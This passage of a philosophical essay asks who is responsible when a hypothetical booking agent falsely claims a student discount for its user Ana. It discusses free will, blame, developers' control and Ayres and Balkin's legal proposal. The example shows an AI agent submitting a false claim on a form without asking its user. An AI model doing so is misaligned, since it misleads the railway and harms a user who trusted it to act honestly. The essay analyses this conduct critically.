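Suppose the agent ticks the box, and Ana unknowingly travels on a ticket she wasn't entitled to. Even if the agent acted with functional free will, it isn't necessarily to blame. List thinks responsibility also requires moral cognition, the capacity to think in moral terms, and that other animals lack this although some have free will. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* adds that responsible agents have commitments and can recognise actions as their own. A language model may be able to write a good essay on why fraud is wrong even if nothing in the essay guides what the model does on a booking page.

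It is also unclear what blaming the agent would achieve. If blame is meant to make people better at responding to moral considerations, as Vargas thinks, it has no effect on a system that keeps no trace of the conversation. If blame is something wrongdoers deserve, it presumably has to matter to them.

Martela is more willing to blame machines. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he compares them to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible, and a drone's developer likewise "still carries the main responsibility". *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's announcement of his paper, suggested instead that responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself". The 2026 critique warned about this inference, but it doesn't follow from Martela's argument because, as Frankfurt pointed out,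 two people can each be fully responsible for the same thing.

The interaction view gives a further reason to look at the people involved. Ana controls herself partly by arranging her own surroundings, but the booking agent can do little of this for itself. A developer chose its training, a travel company let it submit forms without asking anyone, and Ana told it to find the cheapest fare. If an agent's control over itself depends partly on such choices, the people who make them take on some of the responsibility for the agent that Ana has for herself. Their shares differ, since Ana had no reason to expect a false claim, while the company could have made the agent check with her first.

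Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses a remote-controlled drone to explain control. Each way the drone can move needs its own button or joystick, and the operator can't control any movement that lacks one. Connecting an artificial agent to a payment card or an email account similarly lets it do new things, and somebody has to provide a limit or check for each.

People often can't exercise that control at the moment of action. As Chai and Railton point out, a driverless car has to avoid a collision before it could consult anyone. Its makers have to exercise their control beforehand, through training, testing and limits on where it drives. If Vargas is right that moral capacities vary with circumstances, makers also have to test an agent in the settings where people will use it, because an agent that refuses to lie in conversation might still give a false answer on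 a form.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law can deal with such cases without deciding what machines intend. Many legal rules depend on a person's intentions, so people might escape liability by leaving the harmful act to a program that has none. Ayres and Balkin would hold these programs to objective standards of conduct, such as reasonable care, and make the people who design, deploy and use them responsible. A court could then ask whether a careful booking service would have let its agent claim a discount without checking that the passenger was a student. This would help the railway recover its fare, but it would not show that anyone had committed fraud, which normally requires a dishonest state of mind that Ana and the company may both have lacked.
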